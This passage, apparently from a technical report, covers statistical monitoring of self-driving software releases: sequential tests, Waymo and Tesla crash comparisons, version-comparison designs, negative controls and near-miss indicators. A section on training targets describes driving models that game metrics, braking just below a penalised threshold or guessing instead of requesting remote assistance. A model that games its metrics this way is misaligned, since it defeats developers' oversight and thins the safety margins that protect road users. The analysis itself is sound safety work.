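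MaxSPRT also gave encouraging results in an early trial on medicines. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes how Brown and colleagues applied it to six years of records on about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four out of five medicines and raised no alarm for two allergy drugs used as negative controls. The researchers had chosen harms that others had already documented, so the trial did not test whether the method can find unknown ones.

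In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, monthly tests gave signals for myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and severe allergic reactions, both of which US studies had also found. They gave no signal for heart attacks or diverticulitis, a bowel disorder. However, a sequential test can count only outcomes that someone has thought to define. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, individual case reports in Israel and the United States, not sequential tests, first revealed the myocarditis problem, and rapid cycle analyses then supported it.

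Early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix suggested a fivefold risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, but the increase did not persist as more data arrived. The first people to receive a vaccine may have a higher risk than later recipients, just as the first roads driven by a new software version may be unusually hard. A drifting baseline can also mislead. When the Datalink's researchers first tried sequential testing, the older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, probably caused by better data collection.

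Slow records also delay detection. Gandhi and colleagues at the vaccine maker Pfizer report that some Datalink studies waited 12 weeks until their data were nearly complete. A car with good telemetry can transmit a crash record almost immediately, but a carmaker that relies on customers to report crashes could replace a version before a 12-week wait is over.

Gandhi and colleagues reviewed 18 recent studies of this kind, all on vaccines. They point out that vaccines suit the method because a reaction usually follows within a known period and many people receive a new vaccine quickly. Crashes meet the first condition even better, because the driving version in use at the time is known. But a new version may not accumulate enough miles to meet the second.

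### Finding harmed groups from individual reports

An average crash rate can stay level while one group suffers more harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops sequential tests that look for such groups in reports from the people affected. For each group, the test checks whether its share of reports exceeds β times its share of everyone who uses the system. For example, if cyclists accounted for 5% of a robotaxi's encounters, a test with β = 2 would look for evidence that they made more than 10% of the reports.

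A group may account for a large share of reports only because it reports harm more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore divide β by the largest plausible difference in reporting. If a group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average, and its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users (β = 1.75), its true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Confirming the 1.25 limit requires data beyond the reports themselves.

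They tried three versions of the test on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in VAERS, the US vaccine database. The 29 overlapping groups were defined by age, sex or both, and vaccination records supplied each group's expected share. The researchers set the chance of any false alarm across all groups at 10%. With β = 2 and the reports in their original order, a betting test similar to the one above flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. A faster test that relies on a large-sample approximation flagged the men on 22 February, after 34 reports.

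The researchers already knew to examine myocarditis, so these dates are less impressive than they look. They also had to estimate the number of people vaccinated in each age and sex group by multiplying the separate shares for age and sex.

The second trial used 2019 US mortgage data on about 183,000 applicants refused by three of the largest lenders. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. No reporting system existed for these applicants, so they simulated reports in three ways. Applicants in better financial health were more likely to report in the first simulation and less likely in the second, and every refused applicant reported in the third.

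With β = 1.2, the betting test took an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag its first group, depending on who reported. The groups it flagged first averaged 1.65 to 1.70 times the overall risk of this kind of refusal. With β = 1.8, it took about 4,600 to 16,400 reports, so requiring a larger disparity can make detection far slower. The approximate test was usually quicker but sometimes flagged the wrong groups. With β = 1.6 and more reports from people in poor financial health, the groups it flagged first averaged only 1.05 times the overall risk.

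For automated driving, the hardest requirement to meet may be knowing each group's normal share. A developer would need to estimate how often its cars encounter cyclists or wheelchair users and how many of them report a problem. Like other comparisons of shares, the test also misses a version that is more dangerous for every group by the same proportion, so it cannot replace a test of the overall crash rate.

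### When the next release comes first

The 22 weeks in the main example may be longer than a version stays in use. Waymo's version labels are too coarse to show how often it releases updates, but Tesla's October 2026 release was numbered 14.3.13, which suggests frequent small revisions. The table uses Kulldorff and Silva's results to show how likely MaxSPRT is to catch a rise before a version is replaced. It assumes 0.8 expected injury crashes per million miles, 0.4 million miles a week and at least three crashes before MaxSPRT can signal.

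| Weeks in use | Expected crashes | Chance of detecting a doubled rate | Chance of detecting a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 23% | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 32% | 65% |
| 16 | 5 | 51% | 91% |
| 31 | 10 | 73% | 99% |
| 63 | 20 | 94% | Over 99% |

A version withdrawn after six weeks without an alarm has therefore not passed a demanding test. The developer should record the result as inconclusive, keep adding late reports, and not treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the next version is safe.

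It can also continue the calculation across releases. Suppose three successive versions each drive 3 million miles and have twice the old crash rate. Each version averages 4.8 crashes, compared with 2.4 expected at the old rate, which adds 0.93 to Wald's figure. No single version comes close to the limit, but together they reach about 2.8, just enough for an alarm. This works only if the fault persists through all three versions. If only the third has the fault, the first two contribute about −0.74 each, and the total is −0.5. A CUSUM would usually do better here because it discards most of the earlier deficit.

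The developer could instead put more cars on the new version to get an answer sooner, but this could expose more people to a fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises a compromise called confidence bootstrapping. The developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe driving raises confidence that the next period will also be free of failures.

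Restarting the test at every release also makes false alarms more likely over a year. If a developer releases nine versions a year and each test uses its full 5% false-alarm allowance, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 37%. A developer that wants a yearly limit has to divide the allowance among the versions.

### Carrying evidence to the next version

A developer may also want to use an old version's safe miles as evidence that a new version is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much support those miles can give, using conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues later used for the change from winter to summer. In the example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that version A is a hundred times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor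 can be 95% confident that A is at least as safe as humans. The developer then replaces A with version B.

| Prior confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% about whether B is at least as safe as A requires 19 million miles of driving, about five weeks for the whole fleet in the earlier example. With 80% confidence, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, because the assessor had a strong direct belief in A's safety but only a weaker belief about how B compares. Driving A further can even increase the miles B needs, because a better record for A makes it more likely that A is exceptionally safe and B is worse. The crucial assumption is the confidence that B is no worse, which has to come from evidence such as simulation and regression tests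 because A's miles cannot provide it.

Reliability growth models instead assume that past improvement will continue. They fit a trend to earlier failures and extend it to the next version. One such model predicted reasonably well how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. But a new release can be much worse than the last despite the trend, and the forecast won't change until failures occur. Growth models are therefore useful for planning tests but a poor basis for approving a release.

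The partial pooling in Jang's insurance model assumes that a new version is a typical member of the family, but a version that is seriously worse than its predecessors would not be typical. The study's mileage estimates were also broken down by city but not by version, so its estimates of version effects may partly reflect how far each version drove.

A developer could also reuse evidence for particular driving conditions. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) combines data from the whole fleet to estimate the accident rate in each condition, such as motorway driving or heavy rain, and then weights those rates by the conditions an individual car meets. The examples are invented because the US, UK and German crash databases that Popov examined lacked the necessary detail. A developer could extend this method by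 keeping the old estimates for conditions that an update did not affect. Retraining for rain may also change how the car drives in sunshine, so the developer would have to test whether driving in those conditions had changed before reusing the miles.

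## Choosing a comparison and checking it for bias

A sequential test limits the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly, but it cannot correct a biased comparison. If a new version drives in harder conditions than its baseline, collecting more miles makes the estimated difference between them more precise without removing the bias.

The right baseline depends on the question. An analyst compares a fleet with people driving in the same places to find out whether it is safer than human drivers, and compares the latest version with the previous one to find out whether the latest is worse.

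A fleet can have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers even while a new fault is hurting people. Through June 2026, Waymo recorded 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Suppose the next version doubles Waymo's rate and drives 10 million miles before anyone notices. It will cause about seven extra injury crashes, but its rate will still be 64% below the human rate, and the reduction calculated over all of Waymo's driverless miles will still round to 82%.

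### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis are hard to compare with human drivers mainly because the companies report many crashes too minor to appear in police records. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by using crash narratives to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each driverless crash to the police. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund. They classed 22% of Level 4 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, then compared Waymo's driverless rate of such crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended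 them 40% less often.

Teoh and colleagues warn that nobody can keep coding narratives by hand as fleets grow. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to code them. On a comparable set of crashes, the model rated 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, close to the institute's 21.6%. Jang also tested the model by making small edits to 50 narratives. Adding a real reason to call the police, such as an injury, raised the rating in at least 94% of cases, but edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name, changed the rating in about 18%.

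Both methods rely on narratives written by the operators, which can leave out relevant facts. Jang found 512 crashes for which the report form named a police agency. The model rated 240 of them as not reportable, nearly always because the narrative did not mention the police. In the institute's hand-coded data, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that coders judged not reportable. If that share also held for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting those police-involved crashes as reportable would shrink the 68% gap to about 50%. The true effect is probably smaller, since police may attend a robotaxi crash that two human drivers would have settled between themselves.

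Waymo's own comparison mostly avoids this judgement by concentrating on injuries and airbags. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national human rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are. For injuries,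 Waymo also adjusts for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

An empty robotaxi has no occupants who could be injured, which could bias a comparison of injury crashes with human drivers. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share that caused an injury. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the overall reduction. However, Waymo does not adjust for time of day, and it has driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

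There is strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has fewer injury crashes than local human drivers, but the evidence about any single release is much weaker because Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles. Waymo says that dividing them would reduce statistical power, and it relies on checks before release to show that new software is safe. The overall result could also hide a large increase in one type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicted 404. If that number had tripled, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

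### Tesla's evidence for Europe

Tesla compares supervised driving with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features. The table shows major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that fires an airbag or another pyrotechnic restraint. The last column compares the same supervised rate with the rate for manual driving in Europe.

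| Road | Supervised | Manual | Ratio (95% interval) | Ratio to European manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 1.00 |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.57 |
| Busier town streets | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.84 |
| Local access roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.96 |

Supervised driving did better on every type of road in North America. It had no clear advantage over European drivers on highways or local access roads, although that comparison also reflects differences between the two continents' roads.

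Tesla cannot separate its data by conditions such as weather, traffic, time of day and the complexity of the situation, and it acknowledges that these may influence when drivers switch the system on. Suppose crashes are three times as frequent in rain, and rain accounts for 20% of manual miles but only 5% of supervised ones. Supervised driving would then have a 21% lower crash rate even if it were no safer in rain or in dry weather. Rain alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 0.31, but several such differences could together have a larger effect. The figures also include the effect of the supervising driver.

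A comparison with human drivers cannot replace a comparison over time, as Tesla's highway data show. The major collision rate under supervision was still 45% below the manual rate, even though it rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, from 29 collisions in 288 million miles to 142 in 1,206 million. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 75%, so the data are too uncertain to establish whether the system got worse. Tesla points out that the manual highway rate also rose, by 4.6%, but that figure is an estimate from its regression model, and the rate calculated directly from collisions and miles fell by 0.8%. On busier town streets, the supervised rate fell by 43%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

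### The dispute over Tesla's public claims

Tesla has made much larger claims elsewhere, including that cars using the system travel over seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. In June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims. Their letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four main criticisms:

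- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category.
- It compared fairly new Teslas with a much older national fleet.
- It attributed a crash to the system only if the system had been active within five seconds of impact, while the SGO uses 30 seconds.
- Its telemetry can miss crashes that destroy the car's communications equipment.

The first two criticisms do not apply to the table above, which uses one definition of a collision and compares Teslas with Teslas. But the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Tesla's dashboard also compares supervised driving with its early cars that lack active safety features. Supervised driving looks 3.4 to 9.6 times as safe as those cars, depending on the road, but only 1.7 to 3.2 times as safe as the better-equipped cars.

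The five-second window affects the table. If another 20 highway collisions happened between 5 and 30 seconds after a driver took over, moving them from the manual column to the supervised one would raise the ratio from 0.55 to about 0.64. Tesla would still have an advantage, but a shorter window favours the system. The system has far fewer collisions than manual driving, so each one moved changes its rate more. Missing telemetry should distort the ratio less, as long as the cars fail to report a similar share of collisions in both modes.

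Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that Tesla also presented its figures to the Swedish and Dutch authorities. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment, according to Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 and told Reuters that it does not base decisions on marketing claims or outside statistics. Tesla writes that RDW took part in a months-long audit of the collision data on Tesla's dashboard. Even if an audit confirms the counts, the information about weather and traffic is still missing.

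### Comparing a version with the one before

Comparing versions avoids the problem of matching robotaxi reports with police records. Other biases remain, and they depend on how the developer releases the update.

| Design | What the analyst compares | Main biases left |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The whole fleet on the old version, then on the new one | Season, new cities, a release that follows a bad month |
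| Same vehicle | Each car before and after its own update | Season, drivers' growing experience, cars wrecked before the update |
| Staggered release | Updated cars and cars still waiting, in the same weeks | Early adopters, hand-picked cities |
| Randomised release | Cars that get the update now or later by lottery | Skipped updates, contact between the groups, changes in crash detection |

A **before-and-after comparison** is the easiest kind to make, but also the easiest to get wrong. An update released in October will be used on darker evenings than the version it replaces. If a developer rushes out a fix after an unusually bad month, crashes will probably fall the next month even if the fix does nothing.

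Expanding a fleet into new areas can also bias the comparison. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe how one driverless service grew in San Francisco. Its early test areas had lower human crash rates than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars drove so much in dense districts that the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. They advise adjusting the baseline whenever a fleet moves into riskier areas.

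That adjustment can overcorrect if it relies on human crash rates, because streets that are hard for people may not be equally hard for software. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, but Waymo's rate is lower in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86). If a new version drove more of its miles in San Francisco, its advantage over humans would seem to grow even if it drove as before in both cities. It is safer to compare the two versions within each city and then combine the results.

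Comparing each car's crash rate before and after an update removes the effect of lasting differences between cars, such as a careless owner or a home on a dangerous road. Suppose 30 cars each have one crash, and all of them drove equally far on both versions. If 12 crashes happened before the update and 18 after it, the estimated rate ratio is 1.5. Cars that never crash add nothing to this estimate. A change of season or the driver's growing experience with the system can still bias the comparison. So can including only cars that ran both versions, because cars wrecked on the old version drop out while cars wrecked on the new one stay in, which makes the new version look worse.

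**Staggered release.** When an update reaches cars in stages, the cars that don't have it yet show what would have happened without the update. The table gives invented rates of minor crashes per million miles.

| Group | Before the first updates | After the first updates |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, now updated | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Later adopters, still on the old version | 1.0 | 1.25 |

After the update, the early adopters crashed 2.4 times as often as the other group, but they had been crashing twice as often before it. Their rate rose by 50%, while the other group's rose by 25% without the update, perhaps because winter had begun. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 leaves a rise of 20% that the update may have caused.

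This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the update. The assumption fails if early adopters live mostly in snowy states, or if the developer starts in a city where roadworks are about to finish. An analyst can test the assumption by checking whether the two groups' rates moved together in earlier months, before either group had the update.

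Randomly choosing which cars update first makes the early and late groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has measured. This takes little extra work, because large fleets often update in stages anyway. A robotaxi company could even randomly choose each night which version each car runs the next day.

The analyst should compare the groups as the lottery assigned them, because owners who postpone an update may differ from those who install it at once. This understates the update's effect. If a fifth of the cars in the update group stay on the old version and the new one doubles the crash rate, the measured ratio will be about 1.8. The groups can also affect each other, as when a car on the new version blocks a junction and causes a crash between two cars on the old one. And if the update detects more crashes, the new version can look worse despite the lottery.

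The betting test described earlier took 28 weeks to detect a doubled injury crash rate with 10% of miles on the new version. Raising that share to half would cut this to about 11 weeks, but the new version would cause about 18 extra injury crashes before the test detected the problem, instead of 9. A lottery is hard to justify when the update fixes a known danger, because the cars left waiting would be exposed to that danger for longer.

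### Outcomes that the update should not change

Unless a release is randomised, an analyst cannot know every difference between the groups, but can check for bias with a negative control, an outcome that the change under study cannot affect. Any apparent effect on that outcome reveals bias. Suppose collisions with moving vehicles rise by 30% per mile after an update, but damage to the same cars while they are parked and switched off rises by 25%. Most of the rise in collisions is then more likely to come from busier streets or better damage detection than from worse driving.

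Crashes in which a car is struck from behind seem a natural comparison, because the other driver usually appears to be at fault. Researchers have also used counts of these crashes in place of missing mileage, reasoning that a car will be struck in proportion to how much it drives. This method is called quasi-induced exposure. Jang used it and found that driverless cars did the striking in about 12 severe rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were struck, while the two numbers were equal for human drivers.

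The institute's study included mileage, so its data can be used to test the assumption that being struck depends only on distance driven. If that were true, Waymo's cars would have been rear-ended as often per mile as human drivers, but their rate was 40% lower. Driving style probably explains part of the difference. In this case, the error makes Waymo look worse. Its rate of striking others per mile was 9% of the human rate, but dividing that by its struck rate, which was 60% of the human rate, gives 15%.

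Jang worried about the opposite error, that abrupt braking might cause driverless cars to be struck more often. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so Jang saw no sign of this bias. The check is not conclusive because it would miss cars that braked hard without stopping. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that any type of crash can substitute for mileage when the system controls the whole driving task.

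A faulty negative control can hide the harm an analyst is looking for. Suppose a new version brakes for no reason, which increases rear impacts by 50% but leaves its other crashes unchanged. An analyst who used rear impacts as a negative control for traffic danger would conclude that the streets had become 50% more dangerous and that the new version had cut other crashes by a third.

A narrower outcome, such as being hit after standing at a red light for at least ten seconds, is easier to defend. The software still affects how often the car stops at lights and how much room it leaves in front, so the developer should count these impacts per stop rather than per mile. Damage to lawfully parked cars is an even better choice. For a Level 2 system, the developer can also use crashes during manual driving in the updated cars, unless the same update changed emergency braking.

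### Turning negative controls into a wider margin of error

The result from a single negative control may be off by chance, or the control may have a bias of its own. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used 93 negative controls to study the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. They chose outcomes that the vaccine should not cause, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, and estimated a rate ratio for each. Without bias, the estimates should scatter around 1 only by chance. Any extra scatter shows how large the study design's systematic error tends to be.

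The method, called empirical calibration, works with the logarithm of the rate ratio. It summarises the bias across the negative controls by its mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new estimate *b* with standard error *s*, the calibrated test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − μ) / √(σ² + *s*²).

Subtracting μ corrects the average bias, and adding σ² widens the margin of error to account for variation in the bias. Suppose a new driving version has an estimated rate ratio of 1.5, with *s* = 0.2. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.01 to 2.22, which suggests a real increase in the crash rate. If the negative controls give μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the estimate falls to 1.36 and the interval runs from 0.78 to 2.36, assuming that the bias does not depend on the size of the true effect. The interval now includes 1, so the crash rate may not have changed. More miles would shrink *s* but not σ, so even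 with unlimited driving, an estimate of 1.5 would not be significant unless the comparison were less biased.

Schuemie and colleagues tested the method on two designs, checking the data monthly for nine months. One compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous season, adjusting for age and sex. This is much like comparing a new version with last year's fleet. The other compared vaccinated people with themselves at different times, leaving out the 30 days before vaccination because people tend to be unusually healthy just before they are vaccinated. The table shows how many of the 93 negative controls gave a false alarm, against a target of 5%.

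| Adjustment | Previous season | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Sequential limit (MaxSPRT) only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous season, correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated looks did. The comparison within the same people had little bias before correction. Its percentages differ by only one to three outcomes out of 93, too few to show that one adjustment was better than another.

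In simulations with bias, calibration often caused the test to miss more real harms. The researchers could not measure this effect in the vaccine data because the data included no outcomes that the vaccine was known to cause. Calibration also assumes that the bias in the comparison of interest resembles the bias in the negative controls. The researchers admit that this is "a leap of faith", but argue that assuming no bias at all is a bigger one.

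Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 negative controls, and a car developer may struggle to find that many crash types that driving software cannot affect. The developer could instead use sham updates, choosing past dates when the software did not change and running the same before-and-after comparison around each. The true ratio would be 1 for each date, so the spread of the results would show how much season, expansion and reporting normally distort the comparison. If the spread is wide, the developer has a good reason to randomise its next release.

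## Watching for near misses and changed behaviour before crashes

Even a fair comparison of two versions requires enough crashes, and a developer may replace a version before they occur. Developers therefore also watch leading indicators, which are frequent, less harmful events such as hard braking. Wald's test needs about 7.2 expected events to detect a doubled rate, whatever the events are. For injury crashes in the earlier example, that takes 22 weeks. If near misses are 100 times as common as injury crashes and double when the crashes double, it takes less than two days. However, it is hard to know whether the two rates rise together.

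### What developers can count

| Indicator | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a threshold | Braking hard for a child is correct |
| Automatic emergency braking | A backup system stopping the car | The backup may miss the same object as the main system |
| Small time gaps | Little time left before contact | The car has to detect the other road user |
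| Traffic violations | Speeding, running a red light | A misread light leaves no violation in the log |
| Human interventions | A supervising driver taking over | Wary drivers take over more often |
| Remote assistance | Requests for help from staff elsewhere | A version that guesses makes fewer requests |
| Evaluator flags | Driving that software rates as poor | The evaluator misses unfamiliar faults |

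Time to collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed, and time headway is that distance divided by the car's own speed. A car travelling at 15 metres per second, 12 metres behind one travelling at 5, has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and a headway of 0.8 seconds. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) describes how Toyota's Woven Planet scored its driving software in simulation, counting a close call when time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, headway fell below one second, or the car came within 25 cm of another road user.

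In a report for the UK government, Perren and colleagues at TRL, a British transport research company, listed 330 near-miss hazards for driverless shuttles limited to 20 mph and judged which of eight proposed indicators could respond to each. Closeness to other objects could reveal 67% of the hazards, abrupt changes in forward acceleration 47%, and breaking the speed limit only 7%. None of the eight could reveal 19 of the hazards, all of which involved a failure of perception. If the software never registers a cyclist, the log will contain neither a small gap nor any braking, and there may be no other trace of the failure. Partial failures may leave traces, such as objects that vanish, change category rapidly or seem to move impossibly.

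### How well near misses predict crashes

Much of the evidence comes from a study that fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars and recorded ordinary driving. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared the study's 69 crashes, which included any contact with an object, with 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to swerve, brake or accelerate sharply to avoid a crash. Drivers who had more near-crashes also had more crashes, with the expected number of crashes rising by 23% for each extra near-crash.

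The ratio of near misses to crashes depends heavily on how each is defined. Guo and colleagues put it at 10 to 15 near-crashes per crash, whereas Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of City-wide Near-miss Data*, estimated 1,957 near misses per crash in New York City. A developer therefore can't use a published ratio to convert its own near misses into expected crashes.

Near misses also help identify dangerous roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. At one California motorway merge with over 80 crashes in ten years, the hard-braking rate was more than 70 times the state's motorway average.

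The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. After adjustment for road type and other features, the coefficient relating crash rates to the logarithm of hard-braking rates was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results were statistically significant, but an indicator as weak as California's would be of little use for estimating how much the danger had changed. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison could only pick up lasting features of a road.

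Even if roads with more hard braking have more crashes, that doesn't show that software versions that brake hard more often also crash more. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) mapped 3.4 million episodes of harsh braking and acceleration in Milan and found that they reflected the built environment, so a new version could brake hard more often because the fleet had moved to different streets. Where a car brakes matters too. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes.

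### Crashes without a near miss

Near misses are least useful for finding failures to react. In the 100-car study, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead but in only 5 of the 14 crashes of that type. Guo and colleagues did not take this as evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes, because they treated the driver's reaction as part of the outcome. That is reasonable when studying whether rain or traffic raises the risk, but less so when monitoring driving software, because its main function is to react.

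Suppose an old version meets 1,000 dangerous situations, escapes 990 with a sharp manoeuvre and crashes in 10. The next version meets the same 1,000 but fails to react in 10 more, so its crashes double to 20 and its near misses fall to 980. The total of crashes and near misses is 1,000 for both versions, which hides the change. Guo and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Combining the two kinds of event made their estimates more precise, but always made risk factors look less dangerous than they did when only crashes were counted.

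Knipling argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that mixed collections of near misses are not valid evidence about serious crashes. In the 100-car data, crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of 0.99 for weather but only 0.18 for the events that set them off. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but only 7.8% of near-crashes. Lorry drivers attempted no avoiding manoeuvre in 43.8% of serious crashes, but in only 1.5% of the events that researchers' sensors flagged. One study found more flagged events when lorry drivers were less tired, presumably because sleepy drivers don't brake sharply.

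Knipling accepts narrower comparisons, such as between hard braking in traffic and forward collisions in traffic. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) supports a similar compromise. People rated 2,000 near-crashes by severity, and the events proved useful for studying high- and moderate-severity crashes, but the study calls for better indicators of extreme ones. A developer can match each indicator to one type of crash and check whether the two rose and fell together across past versions of the system. With only a dozen or so versions a year, that check will be imprecise.

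### When the indicator becomes a training target

All these studies concern people who had not been trained to lower the indicator. Fleet developers, however, usually train their models on their indicators, because the triggers that detect poor driving also select examples for the next model.

Suppose a developer counts braking above 4 metres per second squared as hard and penalises it in training. The count would fall if the car learned to notice hazards earlier and slow gently, but it would also fall if the car learned to brake at 3.9 when it needs to brake harder. The developer couldn't tell from the count alone which had happened. At 15 metres per second, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 19 metres, while one braking at 3.9 takes 29. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the second car hits them at about 12 mph, even if it starts braking at once. Developers also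 penalise collisions, so in practice the more likely harm is thinner safety margins.

Other indicators have the same weakness. A model trained to request less remote assistance may become more capable or just guess more often. A model trained against an evaluator improves fastest on what the evaluator detects, as the example of close passes and pedestrian crossings showed. Correlations measured before training may therefore not hold afterward.

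Perren and colleagues expect developers to use a regulator's metrics during development once the regulator has defined them. This would help developers understand what the regulator wants, but it would also make the metrics less useful as independent evidence.

### Keeping some evidence independent

A developer can reserve some indicators for monitoring and never train on them. If hard braking falls by 60% after an update but a reserved measure of the room left around pedestrians doesn't improve, the update may not have made the cars safer. The developer must also avoid using the reserved measure to choose between candidate versions. If 20 candidates are equally safe and chance moves each score by about 5%, the best will look about 9% better than the average by luck alone. Reserving data also means the developer can't use it to improve the system. When a reserved indicator reveals a danger,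 the developer has to fix it, and the indicator is then no longer independent evidence about that fault and needs a replacement.

Reviewers can watch randomly chosen drives, including drives that no software flagged. This can reveal faults nobody thought to define, but finding rare behaviour requires a large sample. By the rule of three, reviewers need to watch about 30,000 drives (3 × 10,000) for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one drive in 10,000.

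The table assumes that a drive lasts 15 minutes and that reviewers watch all of it at normal speed.

| Aim | Drives | Hours of video |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of seeing the behaviour once | 6,900 | 1,700 |
| 95% chance of seeing it once | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| 95% chance of seeing it three times | 63,000 | 16,000 |
| Detecting a doubled rate with Wald's test, on average | 72,000 | 18,000 |

Reviewing the drives in the second row would take one person about four years. If reviewers notice only 80% of cases, the number of drives needed rises to 37,000. Yet a fleet making 500,000 drives a week would show the behaviour about 50 times a week. Targeted sampling helps if someone suspects where the problem lies. If the behaviour happens only near schools, and 5% of drives pass one, reviewing 1,500 of those drives gives the same 95% chance of finding it. The developer still needs a general random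 sample to find problems that nobody suspects.

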